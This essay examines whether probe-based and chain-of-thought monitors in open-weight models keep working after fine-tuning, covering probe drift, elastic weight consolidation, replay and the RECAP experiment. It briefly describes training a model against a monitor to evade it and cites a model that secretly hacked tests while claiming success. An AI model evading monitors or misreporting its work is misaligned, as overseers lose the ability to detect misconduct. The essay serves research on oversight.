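# Does monitorability built into open-weight models survive later fine-tuning?

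## What monitorability is and how fine-tuning could undo it

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight language model. Suppose a developer releases such a model with a monitor, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state as it writes and raises a flag when the model is about to state something it has no basis for. When the developer tests the two together, the monitor catches nine in ten such statements. A hospital downloads both and trains the model further on its own discharge notes, so that the model's summaries use the hospital's abbreviations and follow the order its doctors expect. It leaves the monitor unchanged. Afterward, the summaries are better, but the monitor raises far fewer flags.

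That could mean the model now invents less. Or the extra training may have shifted the numbers that the monitor reads, so that it misses inventions it would once have caught. The flag count looks the same either way, and the developer's test can't show which explanation is right, because the developer tested a different model.

### Monitorability, faithfulness and good behaviour

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm or is about to. This depends on the monitor as much as on the model. In their example, a model whose output is faithful but in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French, even though the output may contain everything the monitor needs. A monitorability figure therefore applies only to a particular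 model, monitor and property, and the hospital changed the model while keeping the other two the same.

These OpenAI researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and passes 95% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. They avoid plain accuracy because it depends on how common the bad behaviour is. If one summary in a hundred contains a made-up claim, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Fine-tuning can easily change how often a model misbehaves, so a before-and-after comparison needs a measure that doesn't shift just because that rate does.

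A model's written reasoning is faithful if it gives a complete and true account of the computation behind the model's answer. Guan and colleagues do not require this for monitorability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures both properties (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees the model's reasoning and answer on one question and has to guess its answer to a slightly altered version. The score is how much the reasoning helps the predictor. In the monitorability test, the experimenters insert something into the prompt that changes the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect that influence from the reasoning alone.

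A model's reasoning can be at least partly faithful without being useful to a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had an open model look for security flaws in code. They found traces of its stated reasoning steps in its internal state, and interfering with one of those traces changed some of its verdicts. This is at least partial evidence that the reasoning was connected to the computation. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct reference answer. On 59 held-out tasks, the jury graded the analysis correctly 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

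Monitorability is also separate from good behaviour. Guan and colleagues show two samples of reasoning from a coding task that a model could pass only by cheating. In one, the model writes that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". In the other, the model hacks the tests, writes nothing that reveals this, and tells the user that it has implemented the fix. Both are misconduct, but only the first is monitorable. The reverse also happens, and it matters more for the hospital: a model can behave well while its monitor has lost the ability to detect misconduct, and a test of the model's behaviour will not reveal that loss.

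### Where a monitor can look

The written reasoning is the most convenient place to look, since people and other language models can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, explains why it should be informative. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, information moves upward from layer to layer, and the only way to carry a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it out as text and read it in again. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, and a model that learned from human writing tends to write those steps in human language. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning, but they often do so out of habit.

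Much of the present worry starts with the same paper, in which Korbak and colleagues warned that this kind of monitorability "may be fragile" and described what could break it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning drift away from legible English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it less honest, and so could rewarding good-looking answers, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might reason in internal states and write nothing down. All of these are decisions by the original developer. The paper does not list further training by someone else, and its proposed remedies (measure monitorability, publish the results, and go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls) assume that one party controls the model throughout.

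Some of the warning has since come true at the developers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. By September 2026, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI was disclosing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who test unreleased models at the UK AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties underlying monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

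A monitor can also read activations. For every word the model processes, each layer of the network computes a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, which is available whether or not the model writes its reasoning down. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes form the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. But nobody can read a vector by eye, so someone has to work out which pattern of numbers goes with which behaviour, and that pattern is specific to one set of weights.

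A developer can avoid some of this by building a readable layer into the network. Each unit in the layer learns to represent a named concept, such as "dosage" or "uncertainty", and later computation runs through those units, so an observer can read their labelled values. A label is only as accurate as the match between its unit and the concept, and further training can weaken that match by changing the weights that feed the unit while the label stays the same.

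Any monitorability in most models is a by-product of training. Their reasoning is legible because they learned from human text and found it useful to write out intermediate steps. Monitorability is *instilled* when the developer trains for it. *Monitorability is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) does this for written reasoning by rewarding a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. A developer can do the same for activations by training the model so that a simple classifier can recover chosen facts from its activations.

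Building monitorability into a model may address its fragility for as long as the developer is training the model. But the reward for monitorability is part of the developer's training run and isn't released with the weights. When the hospital fine-tunes the model on discharge notes, its objective covers only those notes. Anwar and colleagues point out that standard training objectives need not preserve distinctions that matter only to a monitor, so one has to measure whether those distinctions survive.

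### Fine-tuning, LoRA, probes and AUC

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its doctors' notes. It shows the model the start of a real note, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word the doctor wrote, adjusts the weights slightly to make the doctor's word more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. The adjustments are meant only to improve these predictions, but they can also change other behavior that relies on the same weights.

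Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many users turn to LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, for example *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096). The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. The two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, but training so few numbers doesn't guarantee a small change inside the model. The activations differ even though *W* is fixed, because the layer's output for an input *x* is now *Wx* + *BAx*, and *x* itself comes from earlier layers that have their own additions.

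A probe is the usual tool for reading activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations at a given layer. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled texts, records the activation vector *h* for each, and fits a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe is *linear* because the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A *frozen* probe, like the hospital's, is fitted on the original model and then left unchanged. A *refitted* probe is fitted afresh on the activations of the changed model.

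Researchers usually report how well a probe separates the cases as its AUC (short for "area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, two summaries with an invented fact and three without make six pairs of one bad and one good summary. If the probe scores the bad one higher in five of the six pairs, its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

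AUC does not depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises a flag. If fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold will get fewer flags. A frozen probe can therefore pass on AUC and still fail in use, so a careful test also counts hits and false alarms at the monitor's original threshold.

### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

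| What happened to the signal | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Removing from the activations what the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed where it was | Works about as well as before | Adds little | Changes behaviour about as much as before |
| It drifted | Works worse | Recovers most or all of the fall | Needs the refitted probe; then as above |
| It is lost, wholly or partly | Works worse | Also works worse | Leaves little to test |
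| It is readable but no longer reflects what drives the behaviour | May work well | May work well | Hardly changes behaviour |

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations without moving the signal that a probe reads. A linear probe reads only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns auditors that a measured change in the representation does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. Running the old probe on the new model with labelled cases would test whether it still works.

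Drift means that the information is still there but the network encodes it differently. The frozen probe gets worse, but refitting it restores its performance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports mostly this pattern after LoRA training. Repairing drift takes little work for anyone who has labelled examples and knows that something needs repairing, but the hospital may well have no such examples and not know that a repair is needed.

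If the refitted probe does worse too, some of the signal is lost. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this test to separate information that is lost from information that has only moved. Drift and loss can occur together. Suppose the probe had an AUC of 0.95 on the original model, the frozen probe scores 0.70 on the changed model, and a refitted probe scores 0.85. Then drift accounts for 0.15 of the fall and loss for 0.10, provided that both probes had the same amount of training data. "Lost" here means that a linear probe can't recover the information, though a more complex classifier might.

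AUC does not measure whether the signal a probe reads still affects the model's behaviour, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the patches that contain the objects, but those patches no longer causally influence the model's answer. Finding this out requires an intervention, which means removing what the probe reads and checking whether the behaviour changes.

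Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did so on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features at a time) to split the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how much a truth probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

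Nobody had fine-tuned that model for the experiment, so a probe can rely heavily on bystanders even before fine-tuning. An intervention after fine-tuning therefore means little without the same intervention before it. It also needs random controls. When Li and colleagues removed the direction that their security probe read, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, but removing random directions changed between 5 and 11. A probe that reads bystanders can still be a good monitor while the bystanders correlate with the real cause, but further training could break that correlation.

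The same reasoning applies less neatly to written chains of thought. The frozen monitor is the same reader with the same instructions, and refitting it means writing a new prompt or using a more capable reader. If no reader succeeds, the text probably no longer contains the information. A strong reader's success can be misleading, because it may guess the behaviour from the task and the final answer without using the reasoning, so it should be compared with a monitor that sees only the model's actions. An experimenter can test whether the text still drives the answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, as Korbak and colleagues also suggest. In a model with a built-in concept layer, the developer's labels serve as the frozen probe.

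### Side effects and deliberate removal

The hospital wants good summaries and is indifferent to the monitor. Any damage it does to monitorability is a side effect, similar to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network sharply loses an old ability when it learns something new. Someone else may download the same model to get rid of the signal. If they have both the weights and the monitor, they can score the model on how well it evades the monitor and keep training until it does.

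Evidence about ordinary fine-tuning transfers badly to fine-tuning that works against monitorability, and vice versa. If a signal survives fine-tuning on ten thousand discharge notes, that is very weak evidence that it would survive training that pushes against it. A property that a determined attacker can remove in an afternoon might still be useful to any hospital that isn't trying to remove it, and most people who fine-tune a model are presumably more like the hospital than the attacker.

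The line between them isn't always sharp. A company that penalises long reasoning to save on computing costs isn't trying to evade a monitor, but the penalty applies to the text the monitor reads. Anwar and colleagues list this kind of compression, along with training against a monitor, among the things that weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does.

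## Elastic weight consolidation: protecting an old ability while training a new one

A neural network that learns task A and then trains only on task B tends to abruptly lose its ability to do A, because training on B changes weights that A relied on. Researchers were describing this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, by 1989, long before anyone built a language model.

One remedy is to mix examples of A into the training on B, so that training has to find weights that suit both. But this requires whoever trains on B to have A's data, and the hospital has only its discharge notes, with nothing from the developer's work on the monitor. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps a record of which weights A depends on instead of the data.

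### The penalty

While the network trains on the new task, EWC minimises

L = L_new + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ_old,i is its value at the end of training on the old task. F_i is the importance of that weight to the old task, and λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term to a spring that pulls a weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to the old task.

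F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the square of how fast the log-probability of the answer changes when weight *i* alone moves, averaged over many examples from the old task. F_i is large if a small change to the weight changes the network's answers a lot, and zero if it changes nothing, in which case the weight can move freely. Near a minimum of the old loss, F_i equals the curvature along that weight, or how sharply the loss rises on either side. Calculating F_i requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway, so it is practical for large networks.

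The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability distribution over the weights given A's data can serve as the starting belief for task B. Nobody can write this distribution down exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, with F_i as its precision along weight *i*. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so the penalty contains a squared distance. This approximation is only good near the old weights. It also treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two weights can each move safely alone but not together.

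The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that perform equally well on A. Because there are so many, there is probably a good solution for B near the old weights.

### A two-weight example

Suppose a network has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The old task's loss is ½[100(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²], which has its minimum at (1, 1) and curvature 100 along θ₁ and 1 along θ₂. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which has its minimum at (0, 0) and curvature 1 in both directions. Training on the new task starts from (1, 1), where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 1.

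With λ = 1, F₁ = 100 and F₂ = 1, setting the derivative of the total EWC loss to zero gives θ₁ = 100/101, or about 0.99, and θ₂ = 1/2.

| Penalty during new training | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.99, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.615 |
| Equal penalty of 1 on both weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| Equal penalty of 18.7 on both weights | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.13 | 0.90 |

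EWC holds the first weight almost still and lets the second move halfway. An equal penalty of 1 on both weights lets both move halfway, which adds 12.6 to the old loss because that loss is so steep along the first weight. Raising the equal penalty until it protects the old task as well as EWC does would leave the new loss at 0.90, not much better than before training.

### Digits and Atari games

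Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they rearranged the pixels of every image using the same random shuffle, so the task was as hard as the original but needed different weights. They trained a network on one shuffle after another without returning to earlier data. With plain training, performance on the first shuffle collapsed once training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second shuffle well. With EWC, the network learned the new shuffle and retained the old one, and its error grew only modestly over a long sequence of tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that a network trained with EWC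 forgot much less than one with plain training, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

The harder test used Atari games and reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from its score. One network trained on ten games in random order, sometimes returning to earlier ones. Each game counted for at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the network never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC it learned several, but it did not match ten separate networks, each trained on one game. Besides EWC, the agent relied on a module for recognising which game it was playing, a separate memory of recent play for each game, and a few weights specific to each game.

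To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that played a single game. Noise that spared the weights with high F_i did less harm than noise applied equally to all weights, so F_i does track importance. But noise confined to directions that were completely unimportant according to F_i should have done no harm, and it did as much as the noise that spared the important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter. This is a problem for protecting a monitor, because a weight wrongly rated as unimportant gets no protection.

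### Importance to a task and importance to a monitor

F_i measures how important weight i is to the objective the developer computes it on. If the hospital's developer computes it on summarising, elastic weight consolidation strongly penalises changes to the weights that carry the monitor's signal only if good summaries also depend on them.

The two-weight example can show the risk if we add a monitor whose loss also has its optimum at (1, 1), but with curvature 1 along the first weight and 100 along the second, the reverse of the old task's. EWC with the old task's F_i still ends at (0.99, 0.5), where the old task's loss is 0.13 and the monitor's is 12.5. The monitor's loss would be 50.5 with no penalty, so EWC still reduces the damage, but testing the old task would show nearly perfect performance and no sign of the damage that remains.

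A developer can add a second penalty with the monitor's own F_i, since quadratic penalties add up. Both weights then end at 0.99, which protects the monitor, but the loss on the new task is 0.98, so the network has learned almost nothing of it. A model with billions of weights has far more room to learn a new task while protecting the monitor, though how much more has to be measured.

EWC can also protect abilities that F_i was not computed on. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma2 on Lithuanian web text with EWC on every weight. They computed F_i on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Without the penalty, the model lost much of its ability to solve school-level maths problems from a different benchmark. With λ above a million it kept that ability, and EWC reduced forgetting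 on all seven English benchmarks. But school maths is closely related to exam questions. It is unknown whether the signal for "this summary contains an invented fact" is closely related to anything in a typical task set, so it is safer to compute F_i on monitorability directly.

This would be straightforward for a monitor like the hospital's. The developer would run labelled texts through the model, score the activations with the frozen probe, and differentiate the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the model's weights. Because the probe stays fixed, the resulting penalty resists moving the signal as well as losing it. That suits a hospital that can't refit the probe, but keeping the signal exactly where it was leaves the weights less free to change for the new task.

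A probe at layer 20 depends only on the layers up to 20, so F_i is zero for every weight above that. The penalty would keep the signal readable, but fine-tuning could still change how later layers use it, or whether they use it at all. Guarding against this would take a further penalty computed on the behaviour itself.

Written reasoning is harder, because a monitor's verdict depends on sampled text, which the developer can't simply differentiate through. The developer could instead estimate F_i on Anwar and colleagues' training objective, which rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict.

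No published study appears to have applied EWC to monitorability by computing F_i on a monitorability objective and then testing a monitor after further training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) comes closest. It studies guard models, which are language models that act as monitors by classifying content as safe or unsafe. Its method adds a penalty that keeps a guard's activations near their original values along a few safety-related directions, weighted by what the paper describes as approximate Fisher information. However, each weight in the formula is the average squared size of the activation along that direction, which doesn't use the derivative of a loss. The method also protects a monitor that is itself being fine-tuned, whereas the hospital changes the monitored model and leaves the monitor as it was.

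### EWC and safety training

Several groups have used EWC or a similar method to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Refusal resembles monitorability in that the developer trains it in and the user's training objective doesn't include it, so these studies are the best available guide to how EWC might affect monitorability.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless maths problems, film reviews or Python code. Afterward they measured the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The table gives that percentage first and the score on the new task second.

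| Fine-tuning method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Matching the old model's final activations | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Replaying stored safety examples | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC helped every time, but it did worst where it mattered most. After maths training, 45% of harmful requests still succeeded. After code training the figure was much lower, but the model had learned less than half as much about coding. Replay mixed in 250 or 500 stored safety prompts along with the original model's output scores for them, and it did far better at little cost. (The RECAP experiment, described in the next section, is closer to replay, since it applies an auxiliary loss at every tenth training step.)

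The activation-matching method penalises changes in the model's last hidden layer on the user's own data, so it needs no safety examples. It is relevant to monitoring because probes read activations. But when Alssum and colleagues made a fifth of the maths training data harmful, 55.6% of harmful requests succeeded against a model trained with this method.

*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired learning of the new domain. EWC was a baseline in both comparisons and might have done better with a more carefully chosen λ. Newer methods try to limit this impairment by penalising less. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits the LoRA update into a part that affects safety and a part that doesn't, and applies a Fisher penalty only to the first.

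*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) explains the loss of refusals after fine-tuning by using Fisher information to estimate curvature on harmful prompts that the model should refuse. The damage depends on how large the curvature is in the sharpest directions and how far fine-tuning moves the model along them. If monitorability works the same way, fine-tuning on two harmless datasets of equal size could damage the same monitor by very different amounts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only the weights or only the activations is not enough, so it constrains both.

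### Could developers ship the penalty?

All of these methods change the training run, and the EWC penalty, like a reward for monitorability, isn't stored in the weights. A user who fine-tunes without the penalty gets the result in the first row of the two-weight table. Alssum and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a company fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the procedure. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) lists EWC among the methods for preserving safety during training and counts the need for control over the training process as one of their fundamental limitations.

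One reply is that developers could publish the F_i values with the weights, and the makers of popular fine-tuning tools could turn the penalty on by default. This is technically feasible. F_i is one number per weight, so the file would have about as many entries as the model. With LoRA, the displacement θ_i − θ_old,i is the corresponding entry of *BA*, so the tool can compute it from the matrices it is already training. The hospital wouldn't need any labelled examples or even need to know that the monitor exists.

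The developer would also have to publish a recipe, because the right λ depends on how the developer computes F_i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues set λ to 400 for Atari. Šliogeris and colleagues tried values from a hundred to a trillion, and found that the model hardly changed when λ was above about a hundred billion. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that papers rarely describe how they compute F_i, that implementations differ, and that the most common one is a particularly crude approximation.

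The bigger problem is that users have little incentive to keep the penalty, since it makes their model worse and gives them no visible benefit. A hospital might never notice a loss of one percentage point, but a company whose coding model scored 8.5 instead of 20.7 would soon find the setting and turn it off. Turning the penalty on by default would therefore help mainly where it barely reduces performance. It would not stop someone who wants to disable the monitor, and a published list of the weights that matter to the monitor might even help that person.

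A developer willing to ship the Fisher values F_i could also ship a few hundred labelled examples. Replaying those examples during fine-tuning would probably protect the monitor better, judging by the evidence from safety training. The hospital could also use them to test the monitor afterward, which it can't do with F_i.

### Forgetting without a penalty

Most users will presumably fine-tune without any penalty, so what they lose depends partly on how they train. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce given answers, as the hospital does with its doctors' notes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Recent studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

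Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing scores on those benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them as the new skill improved. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters, and included two safety datasets in their tests of forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that distilled DeepSeek models showed negligible forgetting of instruction-following after reinforcement learning.

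Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to the model learning from its own current output. Each update reweights answers the model was already fairly likely to give, instead of pulling it toward answers from another source. Reinforcement learning often also includes an explicit penalty for straying from the original model, but Chen and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation because removing it made little difference in most of their runs. They also found that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the model generates new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

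Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, the change in weights, weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, accounted for only 58%, and the change in activations for about half. A penalty based on F_i can still be useful, but these results suggest that F_i misses much of what causes forgetting. A probe, however, can fail from activation change alone, even if every benchmark score holds up.

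*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads (components that move information between word positions) that the same small Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes of training, the model trained with reinforcement learning still used 72.5% of those heads, and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning still used 59.0%. Yet the reinforcement-learning model had the larger KL divergence, the opposite of what *RL's Razor* would predict. I would treat this result cautiously because the original set contained about half of all the heads, so a random selection of similar size would include roughly half of them. The reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so the two models weren't trained independently.

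In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that closely fits the hospital's case. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. They prove that, in a simple linear model, learning such a preference can be enough to cause errors on a task the model had mastered, even when every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids those errors because it never learns the preference. But the purpose of the hospital's training is to teach the model preferences of this kind, namely its abbreviations and its doctors' ordering. If the hospital rewarded those too, the proof would no longer apply.

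LoRA does not prevent forgetting either. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found very significant forgetting with standard LoRA. Adding a KL penalty and replaying data similar to the original training data reduced the forgetting more than sevenfold, without impairing learning on the new task.

These experiments measured abilities, refusals and attention heads, so they do not show that reinforcement learning is the safe choice for monitorability. A model can keep all of its abilities while its written reasoning becomes less informative. Korbak and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning in particular could make reasoning drift away from legible English.

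### Constraining what changes inside: the CLIP study

EWC constrains a model's weights, but a probe reads its activations. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) constrain the activations directly in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and it can classify images without further training. Fine-tuning it on a labelled image collection such as ImageNet makes it better at classifying that collection but often worse at classifying unusual versions of the same objects, such as sketches.

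They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image representations and froze it. They measured how well it still described a fine-tuned model using the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the variation in the representations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A value of 0 means perfect reproduction, and a value above 1 means the autoencoder does worse than it would by always predicting the average representation, whatever the image. They also measured how many of the original features remained in use.

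| Model | Variance unexplained | Feature overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Averaging original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Equal penalty on activation changes | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Sparse-autoencoder penalty | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After plain fine-tuning, the autoencoder was useless for describing the model. Every row uses the same autoencoder, so these figures, like a frozen probe's score, can't show whether features moved or disappeared.

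The sparse-autoencoder penalty has two parts. One penalises any change in an image's representation that the autoencoder's features can't express. The other penalises activating features that were inactive for that image in the original model. Fine-tuning can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active but weaker, and the "pirate ship" feature was now stronger than it.

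Neither activation penalty made the model worse at its new task. Plain fine-tuning reached 81.3% on ImageNet, the equal penalty 82.8% and the sparse-autoencoder penalty 82.9%. On the altered versions of ImageNet, the three methods averaged 59.1%, 64.5% and 64.6% respectively. Morelli and colleagues call the sparse-autoencoder penalty's gain over the equal penalty marginal, though it was larger on a set of wildlife photographs that the original model handled badly.

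The equal-penalty result may be the more useful one for a monitor. A plain penalty on the final activations kept the old autoencoder almost as accurate as before, without any importance values. In the two-weight example, treating every weight alike was a poor trade-off because equal changes to the weights had very unequal effects. Adding importance values to the activation penalty mainly preserved more of the individual features, which would matter to a monitor that relied on a few of them.

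The study covers only image classifiers, and it didn't test whether a monitor still caught anything. A feature can also stay active while its meaning shifts, and neither measure in the table would detect that. Like EWC, the method works only if the person fine-tuning chooses to use it. That person has to keep the original model running alongside the new one, load the developer's autoencoder, and add the penalty to the loss.

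## Keeping facts readable inside a model: the RECAP experiment

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto of StackOne Technologies built a readable signal into a language model and then checked whether it outlasted ordinary training. The studies of elastic weight consolidation and of CLIP also tried to protect something while a model trained further, but none of them ran this test. Dingeto's model is tiny by current standards and the facts it keeps readable are trivial, but this seems to be the most direct published test of the hospital's situation, in which a developer trains for monitorability and the next user doesn't.

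### How RECAP works

A natural-language autoencoder explains a model's activations in words. One network turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Users take a close match as a sign that the text is faithful. For a publicly released pair built for Qwen-2.5-7B, the match was good, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in the explanations measurably affected it. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. Still, an explanation could score well while getting most of its details wrong. To address this, Dingeto trained the underlying model so that an observer can read chosen facts from its activations and check the explanation against them.

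The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches small linear classifiers called heads to one layer of the model. They try to predict the chosen facts from the activation, and training minimises

L = L_LM + w · L_head

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, L_head measures the heads' errors, and w sets how much those errors count. The activations depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of L_head trains the heads to read the activations and also trains the model to produce activations that a linear classifier can read. Unlike in a model with a built-in concept layer, later layers don't have to use what the heads read.

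In the main experiment, Dingeto used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, and read the 768 numbers in each activation at layer 6. At each position in a text, one head predicted which of 64 common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Another predicted which of those words was exactly eight tokens back. Neither task needs human labels, because a program can get the answers from the text. Dingeto then trained the model on another 500 million tokens with the heads attached, and trained a control copy on the same text in the same order without them.

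Most of the words are absent from most 64-token windows, so a head can reach a low loss by always predicting "absent". This happened in a run with 512 target words, and a fresh probe could read none of the words. Dingeto fixed the problem by weighting each "present" case by the inverse of the word's frequency. For a word that occurs in 1.5% of windows, an error on a window containing it then counts about 67 times as much as an error on one without it. With this change, fresh probes read all 512 words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99.

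### What RECAP costs and what it makes possible

A head can score well even when nothing is readable, so all of the paper's readability results come from independent probes. Dingeto fitted these probes after the model was trained, using text it had not seen in training, and scored them on a separate part of that text. An outside auditor would also have only the finished model and no part in its training.

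| Training | Added language-modelling loss (nats) | AUC of independent probes |
|---|---|---|
| No heads (control) | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 words, unweighted, w = 1 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 words, unweighted, w = 1 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, weighted, w = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, weighted, w = 1 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

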